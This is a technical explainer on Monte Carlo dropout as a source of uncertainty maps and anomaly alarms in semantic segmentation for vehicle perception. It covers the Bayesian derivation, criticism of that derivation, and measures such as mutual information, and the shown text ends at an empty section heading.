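# Monte Carlo dropout as an uncertainty signal and anomaly detector in safety-critical perception

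## Why a segmentation network needs a second signal

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) estimates how uncertain a neural network is about a prediction. An engineer runs the network many times on the same input, switching off a different random selection of its internal units each time, and measures how much the results differ. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) named the method and justified it mathematically, and it is still a common baseline for uncertainty in deep learning. Researchers have also proposed it as an alarm for the perception systems of vehicles and robots. They reason that if the results differ for part of a scene, this may indicate a problem there, such as an object of a kind missing from the training data or false data that an attacker fed to a sensor.

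The proposal fits semantic segmentation particularly well, where the task is to give every pixel of an image a class label, such as road, pavement, car or sky. Cityscapes, a standard collection of street photographs, has 19 classes and images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so each image needs about two million labels. Success is usually measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotator gave that class, divided by the number that at least one of them gave it. The mIoU is the average of this ratio over all classes.

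Fully convolutional networks made segmentation a deep learning task in 2015, transformers followed, and the current trend is to adapt large pretrained foundation models. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) fitted a small output network to SAM2, a foundation model for segmentation. The larger version reached 82.4% mIoU on Cityscapes, compared with the 83.3% they list for Mask2Former, a transformer from 2022.

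Segmentation also works on laser scans. A LiDAR sensor measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation*, project those points onto a flat overhead grid, count the points in each cell, and train a network to estimate the probability that the ground in each cell is visible to the sensor. The network handles grid cells the same way an image segmentation network handles pixels.

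### What a softmax score of 0.99 means

For each pixel the last layer of a segmentation network produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If f_k is the raw score of class k, its softmax output is

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_r exp(f_r),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Take a pixel with raw scores of 6 for road, 1 for pavement and 0 for car. Road gets 0.99, and the other two share the remaining hundredth. Adding 100 to all three raw scores would change nothing, because only the gaps between them matter.

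The highest of these outputs, the maximum softmax probability, requires no extra computation and can be read as a measure of confidence. Training partly justifies that reading, but only for inputs similar to the training data. It raises the output for the correct class on the labelled pixels and does not control the scores on inputs unlike them.

Gal and Ghahramani illustrate this with a sketch that has one input variable x and two classes. The training data lie between two dashed lines. A solid curve shows the function that the network has learned, which gives a single raw score for every x, including those outside the lines. At a point x*, far from the data, the curve is high, so the softmax output for class 1 is 1. But many other curves would have fitted the data just as well, and the sketch shows them as a shaded band around the solid curve. Suppose that the band ran from −5 to +15 at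 x*. The softmax outputs for class 1 would then range from below 0.01 to almost exactly 1, so the data would not settle the class, which the single curve does not show. Gal and Ghahramani conclude that people often mistake softmax outputs for model confidence.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the drawing illustrates a general property of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region its raw scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant. Because of this geometry, an input multiplied by a larger and larger factor eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gap between the top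 score and the others grows linearly with the factor, and the softmax output of the top class approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the weights.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not strictly apply to photographs. Hein and colleagues tested the effect on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They scaled up images of random noise until the network put 99.9% on one class, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range of pixel values, 99.9% of them still scored above 95%. The failure was milder on ordinary but unfamiliar pictures. The average top score was 0.95 on the network's own test photographs and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. That is lower, but still far above the 0.10 that an even spread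 over ten classes would give. The top score is therefore a weak signal of unfamiliar input, and any signal that takes more computation has to beat it to be worth using.

The flaw comes from the standard design and is not inherent to neural networks. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an output class of a particular form, which most segmentation networks lack, prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data.

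Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a wrong answer with 95% confidence may go unquestioned, whereas a high reported uncertainty gives a person the chance to step in. Kendall and Gal (2017) open *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* with the May 2016 crash that caused the first death involving an assisted driving system. The perception system had mistaken the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Kendall and Gal suggest that the system might have made a better decision if it had assigned a high uncertainty to that output. This is conjecture about one accident, but it shows why engineers want a second signal that rises when the label is wrong, even if the softmax score stays high.

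### Dropout in training, and what MC dropout adds

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, in which a large network fits patterns in its training set that do not recur in new data. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, attribute part of this problem to co-adaptation, in which units come to depend on particular other units to compensate for their errors. Dropout makes those other units unreliable. For each training example, every unit stays active with a fixed keep probability p and otherwise outputs zero. The paper reports that p = 0.5 is close to the best choice for hidden units in a wide range of tasks, with a value nearer to 1 for the inputs. Many later papers instead quote the dropout rate, which is 1 − p.

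Each random choice of units to drop leaves a "thinned" network made of the surviving units. A network with n units contains 2^n of these, all sharing one set of weights, and training updates a different one at every step. In ordinary use after training, all the units are active, and the engineer multiplies their outgoing weights by p, the probability of keeping a unit during training, so that each unit receives, on average, the same input as before. This gives a single fixed answer that approximates the average over all the thinned networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best earlier error for a plain network was 1.60%, and dropout with the same type of unit lowered it to 1.35%.

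Srivastava and colleagues also tried sampling thinned networks at test time, which is more laborious than scaling the weights, and used only the mean of the predictions. On MNIST, they needed about 50 samples to match the weight-scaling shortcut.

MC dropout keeps dropout on at test time and runs the network T times on the same input. The mean of these stochastic passes is the prediction, and their spread, which ordinary dropout does not compute, measures uncertainty.

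Gal and Ghahramani showed what this spread can look like in a small experiment. They trained a network on MNIST, gave it twelve pictures of the digit 1, each rotated further than the last, and ran 100 stochastic passes on each picture. The network labelled the first five pictures 1, the next two 5, and the last five 7. On the upright digit, the raw score for class 1 was well above the others in every pass. On the pictures labelled 5, the scores of the competing classes overlapped. The softmax output for a class could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on which units were dropped, so a single pass might have returned 5 with a softmax output close to 1.

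### Four causes of trouble on a road scene

A segmentation network can go wrong on a street for quite different reasons, and a useful alarm should not treat them all alike.

The most common cause of uncertainty is an ambiguous boundary. Where the pavement meets the road, one pixel may cover a bit of both. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that people labelling training images tend to make their mistakes along these edges, so the network learns from contradictory labels. Small, distant objects cause a similar problem. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. It is present in every street photograph and is mostly harmless, so a car that braked for every uncertain kerb pixel would be unusable.

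Objects of unknown classes are rare but dangerous. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for detecting unexpected objects on roads, starts from the fact that segmentation networks typically predict from a closed set of classes. Softmax outputs must add up to 1 over that set, so the network will label a sofa in the lane as road, car or another known class. Uncertainty about the sofa is epistemic, meaning that it reflects what the model has not learned, and training on photographs of sofas on roads could reduce it. The line between known and unknown classes is also unclear. If the training data contain cars, a van may or may not count as new, so the benchmark has a separate task of finding every obstacle on the road, whether or not its class is known.

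The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the names suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention because the same variation can count as either, depending on the type of model and the features it receives. For example, a pedestrian who fills only three pixels in one camera's image is too ambiguous to identify, but a sharper camera would show the person clearly.

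A change in weather alters how every class looks without changing the list of classes. Landgraf and colleagues trained the smaller version of their SAM2 model on normal Cityscapes images and tested it on versions with synthetic rain and fog at the most severe settings. The mIoU fell from 76.55% to 46.72% in rain and 53.96% in fog, even though the model had been pretrained on a very large set of images. The sensible response to such weather is to adjust the whole drive, for example by slowing down or handing over control, rather than to react to one spot in the lane, as a car would for a sofa.

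Rain, fog and sofas can cause errors by accident, whereas an attacker chooses the input to make the system err. The classic attack on cameras is the adversarial example, an image altered within set limits, often too slightly for a person to notice, to change the network's answer. For laser scanners, Hallyburton and colleagues distinguish spoofing, which injects laser pulses to make the sensor report false points or lose real objects, from jamming, which blinds the sensor with strong light, and from tampering with the point data after the scan. They also warn of adaptive attackers, who know of a defence and take it into account. For instance, a filter that removes isolated points fails if the attacker arranges false points along the outline of a plausible object.

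Hallyburton and colleagues propose MC dropout as part of the answer. They compute the standard deviation across the passes in each grid cell and flag cells where it exceeds a limit set on clean data. They call the result a confidence map, but high values mean low confidence, so "uncertainty map" is a clearer name.

### The argument in five premises

Disagreement between passes measures how much the network's output varies when dropout randomly switches off units. An alarm has to indicate something about the road, and inferring that from the disagreement requires five premises.

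1. *Passes with different dropped units behave like draws from the models that the data leave plausible.* Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training set about equally well. Bayesian statistics describes them with a posterior distribution, which Kendall and Gal gloss as the set of plausible model parameters given the data. Dropping units changes the effective weights, and Gal and Ghahramani argue, through a derivation from variational inference, that this amounts to sampling from an approximation of the posterior. In terms of their sketch, the passes should trace out the shaded band.

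2. *The disagreement between passes measures what the model has not learned.* Suppose every pass gives a kerb pixel 0.5 for road and 0.5 for pavement. The label is uncertain, but the passes agree perfectly. Now suppose half of the passes give road 0.99 and the other half give pavement 0.99. The average is again 0.5 for each, and this time all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. The premise takes the latter pattern as the mark of missing knowledge, and measures such as entropy and mutual information put numbers on the difference.

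3. *The resulting score ranks errors, and its values can be read as error rates.* Ranking requires only that wrong pixels tend to score higher than right ones, which is enough for picking out the worst tenth of an image for a second look. Reading the values as rates requires calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the pixels labelled with probability 0.9, about 90% should be correct. A score can put every error in the right order and still be far off as a probability. An engineer who must promise a maximum error rate needs both halves of the premise.

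4. *Unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones.* Researchers call an input of a kind not represented in the training data out-of-distribution (OOD). Success on premise 3 does not guarantee this one, because the usual tests of ranking and calibration use images of the familiar kind. On a sofa or in dense fog the thinned networks might all extrapolate in the same direction and agree on the same wrong class. The premise also carries an implicit comparison with the maximum softmax probability, which already drops somewhat on strange inputs and needs only one pass.

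5. *Attacked inputs score higher too, even when the attacker knows of the check.* The detector of Hallyburton and colleagues rests on the opening clause: false points should push the scan away from anything in the training data, and the passes should then disagree. The closing clause asks for much more. An attacker who knows that the vehicle watches the spread has two goals, a wrong output and a low spread, and can search for an input that meets both.

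## How dropout at test time approximates Bayesian inference

Gal and Ghahramani support premise 1, that stochastic passes behave like draws from the plausible models. They show that training with dropout minimises nearly the same loss as an established method for approximating a Bayesian posterior.

### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

A Bayesian treatment of a network puts a probability distribution over its weights instead of giving each a single value. Let ω be all the weights and D the training data, which consist of N inputs x_n and their correct outputs y_n. In the formulas below, p followed by brackets is a probability distribution, and p alone is still the keep probability.

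The prior p(ω) describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood p(D | ω) is the probability that a network with weights ω assigns to the correct outputs in the training set. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

p(ω | D) = p(D | ω) p(ω) / p(D).

To predict the output y* for a new input x*, one averages the predictions of all possible networks and weights each by its posterior probability:

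p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, ω) p(ω | D) dω.

This average is the predictive distribution, and it is wide wherever the predictions of plausible networks differ. As the training set grows without limit, the posterior concentrates and these differences vanish.

The posterior is hard to compute because its denominator, p(D), is an integral of likelihood times prior over every possible setting of the weights. This integral has an exact formula for a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, but not for a deep network, whose output depends on its weights through many non-linear layers. Brute force is also infeasible, because trying just ten values for each of a million weights would take 10^1,000,000 evaluations.

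Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing the integral by moving through the space of weights in random steps, and in the long run they yield exact samples from the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg describe them as computationally demanding and sensitive to their settings. Variational inference needs less computation. It replaces the integration problem with an optimisation problem, which is to find the member of a simple family of distributions q(ω) that is closest to the posterior. A common family gives each weight its own Gaussian, which doubles the number of values to learn because each weight needs a mean and a variance, but the family that Gal and Ghahramani chose adds no extra values.

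### The approximating distribution

For each layer i, they define the random weight matrix as

W_i = M_i · diag(z_i), where each z_ij is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise.

M_i is a matrix of ordinary numbers that training adjusts. The matrix diag(z_i) has the random zeros and ones z_ij on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying M_i by diag(z_i) keeps column j of M_i if z_ij is 1 and sets it to zero if z_ij is 0. Column j holds the weights applied to the output of unit j in the previous layer, so setting it to zero has the same effect as dropping that unit.

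Suppose M has rows (2, −1) and (0.5, 3). The draw z = (1, 0) leaves rows (2, 0) and (0.5, 0), so the second unit no longer affects the layer's output. Two units allow four possible matrices. With a keep probability of 0.9, the full matrix has probability 0.81, each matrix with one zeroed column has probability 0.09, and the zero matrix has probability 0.01.

### From the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the dropout loss

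The usual measure of closeness in variational inference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q(ω) || p(ω | D)) = ∫ q(ω) log [q(ω) / p(ω | D)] dω,

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It contains the unknown posterior, but substituting Bayes' rule splits it into three parts:

KL(q(ω) || p(ω | D)) = −∫ q(ω) log p(D | ω) dω + KL(q(ω) || p(ω)) + log p(D).

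The intractable quantity now appears only in the last term, which does not depend on q and so does not affect the search. The first term is small when networks drawn from q fit the data, and the second is small when q stays close to the prior. Gal and Ghahramani derive the dropout loss from these two terms in four steps in their appendix.

1. *Split the data term.* If the training examples are independent given the weights, the first term is a sum of N integrals, one for each example.

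2. *Estimate each integral from one sample.* Draw a single set of weights ω̂_n from q and use −log p(y_n | x_n, ω̂_n) in place of the integral. This value is noisy but correct on average, which is all that training by small random steps requires. In practical terms, the step means choosing units to drop at random for each training example, as dropout already does.

3. *Approximate the prior term.* Take a prior that gives every weight a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/l². The number l is the prior length-scale. A large l favours small weights and therefore functions that change slowly with the input. The second term then becomes, up to a constant, Σ_i [(p_i l²/2) ||M_i||² + (l²/2) ||m_i||²], where m_i holds the biases of layer i and ||·||² is the sum of the squared entries. The factor p_i appears because a column incurs the penalty only when it is kept.

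4. *Rescale.* Divide everything by τN, where τ is the model precision, meaning 1 divided by the variance of the noise in the outputs. In regression, where the output is a number rather than a class, the data term for one example becomes half the squared error, ½||y_n − ŷ_n||², plus a constant.

The result is

(1/N) Σ_n ½||y_n − ŷ_n||² + Σ_i [(p_i l² / 2τN) ||M_i||² + (l² / 2τN) ||m_i||²].

An engineer who trains with dropout and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, minimises

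(1/N) Σ_n ½||y_n − ŷ_n||² + λ Σ_i (||W_i||² + ||b_i||²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the b_i are the biases. The two expressions have the same form. With the same keep probability p in every layer, the penalties on the weights agree if λ = p l² / (2τN), or equivalently

τ = p l² / (2Nλ).

An exact match also needs a separate coefficient for the biases, since their penalty lacks the factor p.

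With N = 10,000 training examples, p = 0.9, l = 1 and λ = 0.00001, the precision τ is 4.5 and the noise variance is about 0.22. Doubling l would quadruple the precision on the same data, so the formula gives a meaningful noise level only if there is already a reason for choosing l. For classification, Gal and Ghahramani set τ to 1 and replace the squared error with the usual softmax loss. The length-scale is then given by l² = 2Nλ/p, so an engineer who tunes λ for accuracy also changes the prior, probably without intending to.

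Gal and Ghahramani state their result for a deep Gaussian process, but add that it also holds for a neural network with a prior over its weights. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and its covariance function determines how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. They construct a covariance function by averaging over infinitely many random hidden units, then approximate the average with a finite number of units, which gives a network. The type of unit and the prior over the weights fix the covariance function, which matters for alarms because it affects how uncertainty changes away from the data. Someone who works with a Gaussian process directly can choose a covariance function under which uncertainty grows there, while someone who adds dropout to an existing network has to accept the covariance function its units imply.

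### Mean and variance over the passes

Once training has found the matrices M_i, q replaces the posterior in the predictive distribution. Each stochastic pass draws one set of weights from q and returns an output ŷ_t. Over T passes, the estimates for a single numerical output are

mean ≈ (1/T) Σ_t ŷ_t,

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ_t ŷ_t² − [(1/T) Σ_t ŷ_t]².

The term 1/τ is the noise variance assumed around each sampled network's prediction, and the rest is the variance between the networks' predictions. Suppose five passes return 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.6. Their mean is 2.0 and their variance is 0.08. Adding the noise variance of 0.22 from the example above gives a total of 0.30, most of which is noise. Since 1/τ is the same for every input, only the variance between passes can mark one input as more suspicious than another.

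Segmentation is a form of classification, where the noise term disappears. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses MC dropout in this simpler form to separate real astronomical detections from false ones. It averages the class probability over the passes and takes the mean squared deviation from that average as the epistemic variance. Hallyburton and colleagues use a standard deviation, which is the square root of the same kind of variance and cannot exceed 0.5 for a probability. For the kerb pixel in premise 2, the standard deviation is 0.49 when the passes split between road and pavement, and zero when they all give 0.5.

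Gal and Ghahramani expect the predictive distribution to have many peaks, and write that the mean and variance "only give a glimpse into its properties".

### The procedure

An engineer with a trained segmentation network would proceed as follows.

1. Train the network with dropout layers and weight decay in the usual way.
2. Put the whole network into evaluation mode, a setting that deep learning libraries provide for use after training. It switches dropout off. It also makes batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, use averages stored during training instead of statistics from the current batch of images.
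3. Switch the dropout layers alone back to training mode. Batch normalisation and every other layer stay in evaluation mode. Otherwise the output for one image could depend on the images processed alongside it, and the stored averages could drift.
4. Run the network T times on the same input, with a fresh random choice of dropped units each time. Keep the scaling used in training. Many libraries divide the outputs of the surviving units by p, and that division has to stay on.
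5. Save the softmax outputs of every pass and compute their mean and spread.

The passes do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle T copies of the image as one batch. Gal and Ghahramani therefore describe the running time as constant, but the amount of computation still grows in proportion to T, and a vehicle's computer may have little spare capacity.

### Where practice departs from the derivation

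The derivation requires dropout before every weight layer. Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge in their appendix that practitioners do not do this, because ordinary dropout in some positions, such as after convolutions, seemed to make results worse. A layer without dropout has fixed weights, which correspond to a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable value under the posterior. A network with dropout in only a few layers therefore mixes Bayesian layers with point estimates. If dropout comes only near the output, every pass uses the same features from the earlier layers, so the spread of the predictions cannot reflect uncertainty about those features.

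The derivation also takes the keep probability and the length-scale as given. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) reports that most applications set the dropout rate arbitrarily, often at 0.5, or choose it by grid search. For example, *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) inserts dropout after each batch normalisation step and uses a rate of 12.5%, chosen after a search over dropout rates and weight decays showed the best accuracy at rates between 8% and 18%. The rate that maximises accuracy does not necessarily give a spread of the right size.

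The choice of keep probability matters because it directly controls how far the weights vary. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), training adjusts only the matrices M_i and leaves the keep probabilities at the user's values. Under q, a weight with the trained value m has variance p(1 − p)m², an expression that does not include the number of training examples. The true posterior narrows as data accumulate, whereas q narrows only if training shrinks m or the user raises p towards 1. Later layers can still amplify or cancel the variation, so the spread in the output may differ between inputs and may fall as training proceeds, but the form of q does not guarantee either. Concrete Dropout removes part of the problem by replacing the zeros and ones with continuous values during training, so that the network can also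 learn the keep probabilities.

Some engineers add dropout only after training, to avoid retraining a large network. This breaks the derivation more fundamentally, because the weights do not minimise the dropout loss. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023) studied this shortcut for regression in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*. They argue that when a network was trained without dropout, its errors grow quickly as the dropout rate rises. At rates low enough to keep the predictions accurate, the forward passes hardly differ and the variance is far too small.

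They correct this by multiplying the variance by a constant. To calculate the constant, they divide each validation example's squared error by its variance and average the results. With this correction, the shortcut was competitive with dropout used throughout training on eight standard regression datasets and five crowd-counting benchmarks. However, the size of the corrected uncertainty now comes from measured errors rather than the Bayesian argument.

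### The dispute over whether the method is Bayesian

The derivation also has a mathematical gap. The distribution q puts all of its probability on a finite set of weight settings, to which a Gaussian prior assigns probability zero, so the KL divergence between them is not defined. Gal and Ghahramani address this by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian of width σ. The divergence still goes to infinity as σ shrinks to zero, but they point out that a computer has limited precision. At σ = 10^−33, the diverging term log σ is about −76, a constant that has no effect on training.

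Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, strengthen the case for this repair by proving that narrow Gaussians and an alternative repair, which restricts the prior to a fine grid of values, lead to the same limit once one subtracts a growing constant that does not depend on the trained weights. For ordinary dropout, this limit, which they call the quasi-KL divergence, has the same gradients as the loss in Gal and Ghahramani's original method, so training would not change. The paper also criticizes the use of an improper prior, one whose total probability is infinite, but this criticism applies to a variant that multiplies units by Gaussian noise, not to MC dropout, which uses an ordinary Gaussian prior.

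Standard variational inference yields a lower bound on log p(D), which users can maximise to choose settings such as the length-scale. The quasi-KL repair does not guarantee such a bound, and Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why people usually have to tune these settings on validation data. They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a sensible approximation of the posterior.

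In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) call the method "essentially non-Bayesian". They analyse a version that drops individual weights instead of whole units, but both versions can produce only a finite set of networks. In one test, they fitted a curve built from ten basis functions, a problem whose exact posterior has a formula. Dropout allows 2^10 = 1,024 versions of the fitted curve, and none matched the true curve. The divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout approximation was infinite, compared with 3.19 for independent Gaussians and 0.84 for the most flexible Gaussian they tried.

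We can infer little about the quality of the predictions from the infinite score, because any finite collection of models, including a deep ensemble, would receive it. Gal and Ghahramani also note that a mixture of points has variance even though each point has none, and that the network transforms this variance as it propagates to the output.

A more serious objection is that once training has fixed the weights, it has also fixed where every other point lies, because those points come from setting some of the weights to zero. Gal and Ghahramani describe q as highly multimodal, with many separate peaks, but Le Folgoc and colleagues show that these peaks appear even when the true posterior has only one. The peaks result from how q is designed and carry no information about which other solutions would fit the data. Because they all derive from one trained network, Gillis and Trappenberg can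 write that MC dropout stays close to a single solution. The KL objective adds to the problem by penalising q heavily for placing probability where the posterior has almost none and only lightly for missing regions where the posterior has plenty, so the approximation tends to understate uncertainty.

Le Folgoc and colleagues interpret the same computation differently. In their account, dropout changes the model by attaching an on-off switch to every weight, which acts as a prior in favour of sparse networks. Training finds a single best value for each weight but leaves the switch probabilities as the user set them, whereas a full Bayesian treatment would update those probabilities from the data. On this interpretation, the passes show how sensitive one trained network is to having weights switched off at random, at a rate the user chose.

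Both readings lead to the same code and the same numbers, and recent work still uses the original one. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes the passes as equivalent to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, and lists underestimated variance among the method's known limitations. Even if one accepts the equivalence, it shows only that q is the best fit within a very restricted family, and that fit may not be close. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) saw no practical sign of the equivalence in small regression problems, where the spread stayed nearly constant across the input range.

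## From repeated passes to an uncertainty map

After T stochastic passes, each pixel has T sets of class probabilities, but an uncertainty map needs a single number per pixel. Engineers usually choose one of four measures to compute it, and the same pixel can score high on one and zero on another.

### Four measures for one pixel

Let p_t be the softmax output at a pixel in pass t, and let p̄ be the average of these outputs over all T passes. Three of the measures use Shannon entropy,

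H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c,

where the sum runs over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and the maximum is 1 bit for two classes and about 4.25 bits for the 19 classes of Cityscapes.

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average, H(p̄), and measures total uncertainty. Expected entropy averages the entropies of the single passes, (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t), and is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is the difference between them,

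MI = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t),

and is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) sets out the reasoning. Expected entropy is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if one knew the correct model parameters, so it should come from the data. Mutual information is what one would expect to learn about the label by finding out those parameters.

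The fourth measure is the variance between passes in the probability of one class, (1/T) Σ_t (p_t,c − p̄_c)². It also measures disagreement.

The table shows all four for a pixel that is either road or pavement. The first column gives the probability of road in each of four passes, and the entropies are in bits.

| Passes | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
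| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show the contrast from premise 2: passes that agree on even odds, and passes that contradict one another. A map of predictive entropy would give these two pixels the same colour, while a map of mutual information would make the first as dark as possible and the second as bright as possible. The passes of 0.9 and 0.1 combine doubt with disagreement, and the one bit of total uncertainty splits almost evenly between the two.

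When every pass outputs 0.99, total uncertainty is only 0.08 bits and disagreement is zero, and both values would be the same if the pixel were really pavement. All four measures depend only on the outputs of the passes, which are identical whether the label is right or wrong. No other formula applied to those outputs could detect the error, and more passes would not help either if every thinned network makes the same mistake.

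Variance and mutual information weight disagreement between passes differently. If half the passes give 0.45 and half give 0.55, the variance is 0.0025 and the mutual information is 0.007 bits. If half give 0 and half give 0.1, the variance is still 0.0025, but the mutual information is 0.052 bits, about seven times as much. Mutual information therefore gives more weight to disagreement about whether an unlikely class is possible, which could matter if the class is "pedestrian".

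*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) gives another reason for using mutual information, claiming that variance peaks when the average probability p̄ is 0.5, whether or not the passes agree. This is true of p̄(1 − p̄), the variance of the label itself, but the variance between passes is zero when every pass gives 0.5. For two classes, p̄(1 − p̄) equals the variance between passes plus the average of p_t(1 − p_t), so variance splits into two parts as entropy does.

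Published values are hard to compare because many papers use natural logarithms, which lower the two-class maximum from 1 to 0.693. The values also depend on the method used to produce the disagreement. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) compared ten dropout passes with a deep ensemble on the same task. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starts. With dropout, the mean predictive entropy was 0.009 and the mean mutual information was 0.002, so disagreement, the "epistemic" share, made up roughly a fifth of the total. With the ensemble, the figures were 0.021 and 0.013, so the share was about three fifths.

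### Why object edges stand out

An uncertainty map of an ordinary street usually shows bright lines along the outlines of objects, even when almost all the labels are correct.

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality*, compared uncertainty maps from four methods, including MC dropout, on photographs of skin lesions. Where the network's outline was very close to the expert's, all four maps showed a tight ring of uncertainty along the border. Where the segmentation was poor, the MC dropout map also showed high uncertainty in the wrongly labelled regions. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) cites a similar result for MC dropout on three-dimensional medical scans, where uncertainty was highest in small lesions and at lesion borders.

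Contradictory labels along edges explain part of the effect, because they train the network to output middling probabilities there, which raises the expected entropy. But disagreement between the passes also rises at edges, because of the shape of the softmax function. Suppose that dropping some units increases road's lead over pavement by 1 in the raw scores. In the middle of the lane, where road leads by 5, its probability rises from 0.993 to 0.998. At the kerb, where the two classes are level, it rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The same change in the scores shifts the probability about 55 times as much at the kerb.

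Mutual information and variance can therefore be high along a kerb even if the training set contains thousands of kerbs. This weakens premise 2, because the passes disagree there when two familiar classes have similar scores, which doesn't necessarily mean the model has failed to learn something.

Segmentation errors cluster at edges too, so *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* (2025), which segments brain tumours, analyses uncertainty on boundary pixels separately from the average over the image.

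### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Kendall and Gal introduced the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to deep learning for vision. They used MC dropout for the epistemic part. For the aleatoric part, they gave the network a second output for each pixel, a noise level σ, instead of relying on expected entropy. During training, they added random noise of that size to the raw scores before applying the softmax. A large σ flattens the probabilities, which reduces the loss on pixels the network would get wrong and increases it on pixels it would get right. The network therefore learns, without uncertainty labels, to output a large σ where the class is hard to predict.

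They tested this on CamVid, a set of road scenes with 367 training images and 11 classes. As the definitions predict, the average variance of the raw scores between passes fell from 0.00196 with a quarter of the training images to 0.00136 with all of them, while the aleatoric entropy did not fall (0.106 and 0.111).

The results were less clear when Kendall and Gal ran the road-scene network on photographs of rooms, which were unlike its training images. The variance between passes rose almost ninefold, to 0.0118, but the aleatoric entropy also more than doubled, to 0.264. Their depth-estimation experiments support their conclusion that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on data unlike the training set, but these segmentation figures do not. They also found that the two measures ranked pixels similarly, and suggest that when a model represents only one kind of uncertainty, that kind partly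 compensates for the other.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran a larger test in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and computed expected entropy and mutual information for twelve methods, including MC dropout and deep ensembles. The two measures ranked the images by uncertainty in a similar order, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. If they captured different things, the rankings should differ more.

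Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so a model also learns less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. When they paired the output of an ordinary classifier with a separate measure of how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training data, the correlation was only 0.15. The problem therefore seems to come from deriving both scores from the same set of predictions. The softmax arithmetic at the kerb suggests how this happens. When classes have similar probabilities, the entropy within each pass is higher and the differences between passes are also magnified.

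Their experiments used whole-image labels, but results from segmentation are similar. *ValUES* (2024), a framework for testing uncertainty methods in segmentation, found that the separation worked on simulated data but did not necessarily carry over to real data.

There is also a conceptual objection. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the same entropy formula and notes that other researchers have questioned whether it suits distributions over probabilities. One difficulty is that complete ignorance does not produce the highest mutual information. If every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible for a two-class pixel, the predictive entropy is 1 bit and the expected entropy is 0.72 bits, which leaves only 0.28 bits of mutual information. Passes split evenly between 0 and 1 score a full bit, even though they rule out every probability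 in between. Mutual information is therefore better described as a measure of disagreement than of ignorance.

### Where to put dropout, how much, and how many passes

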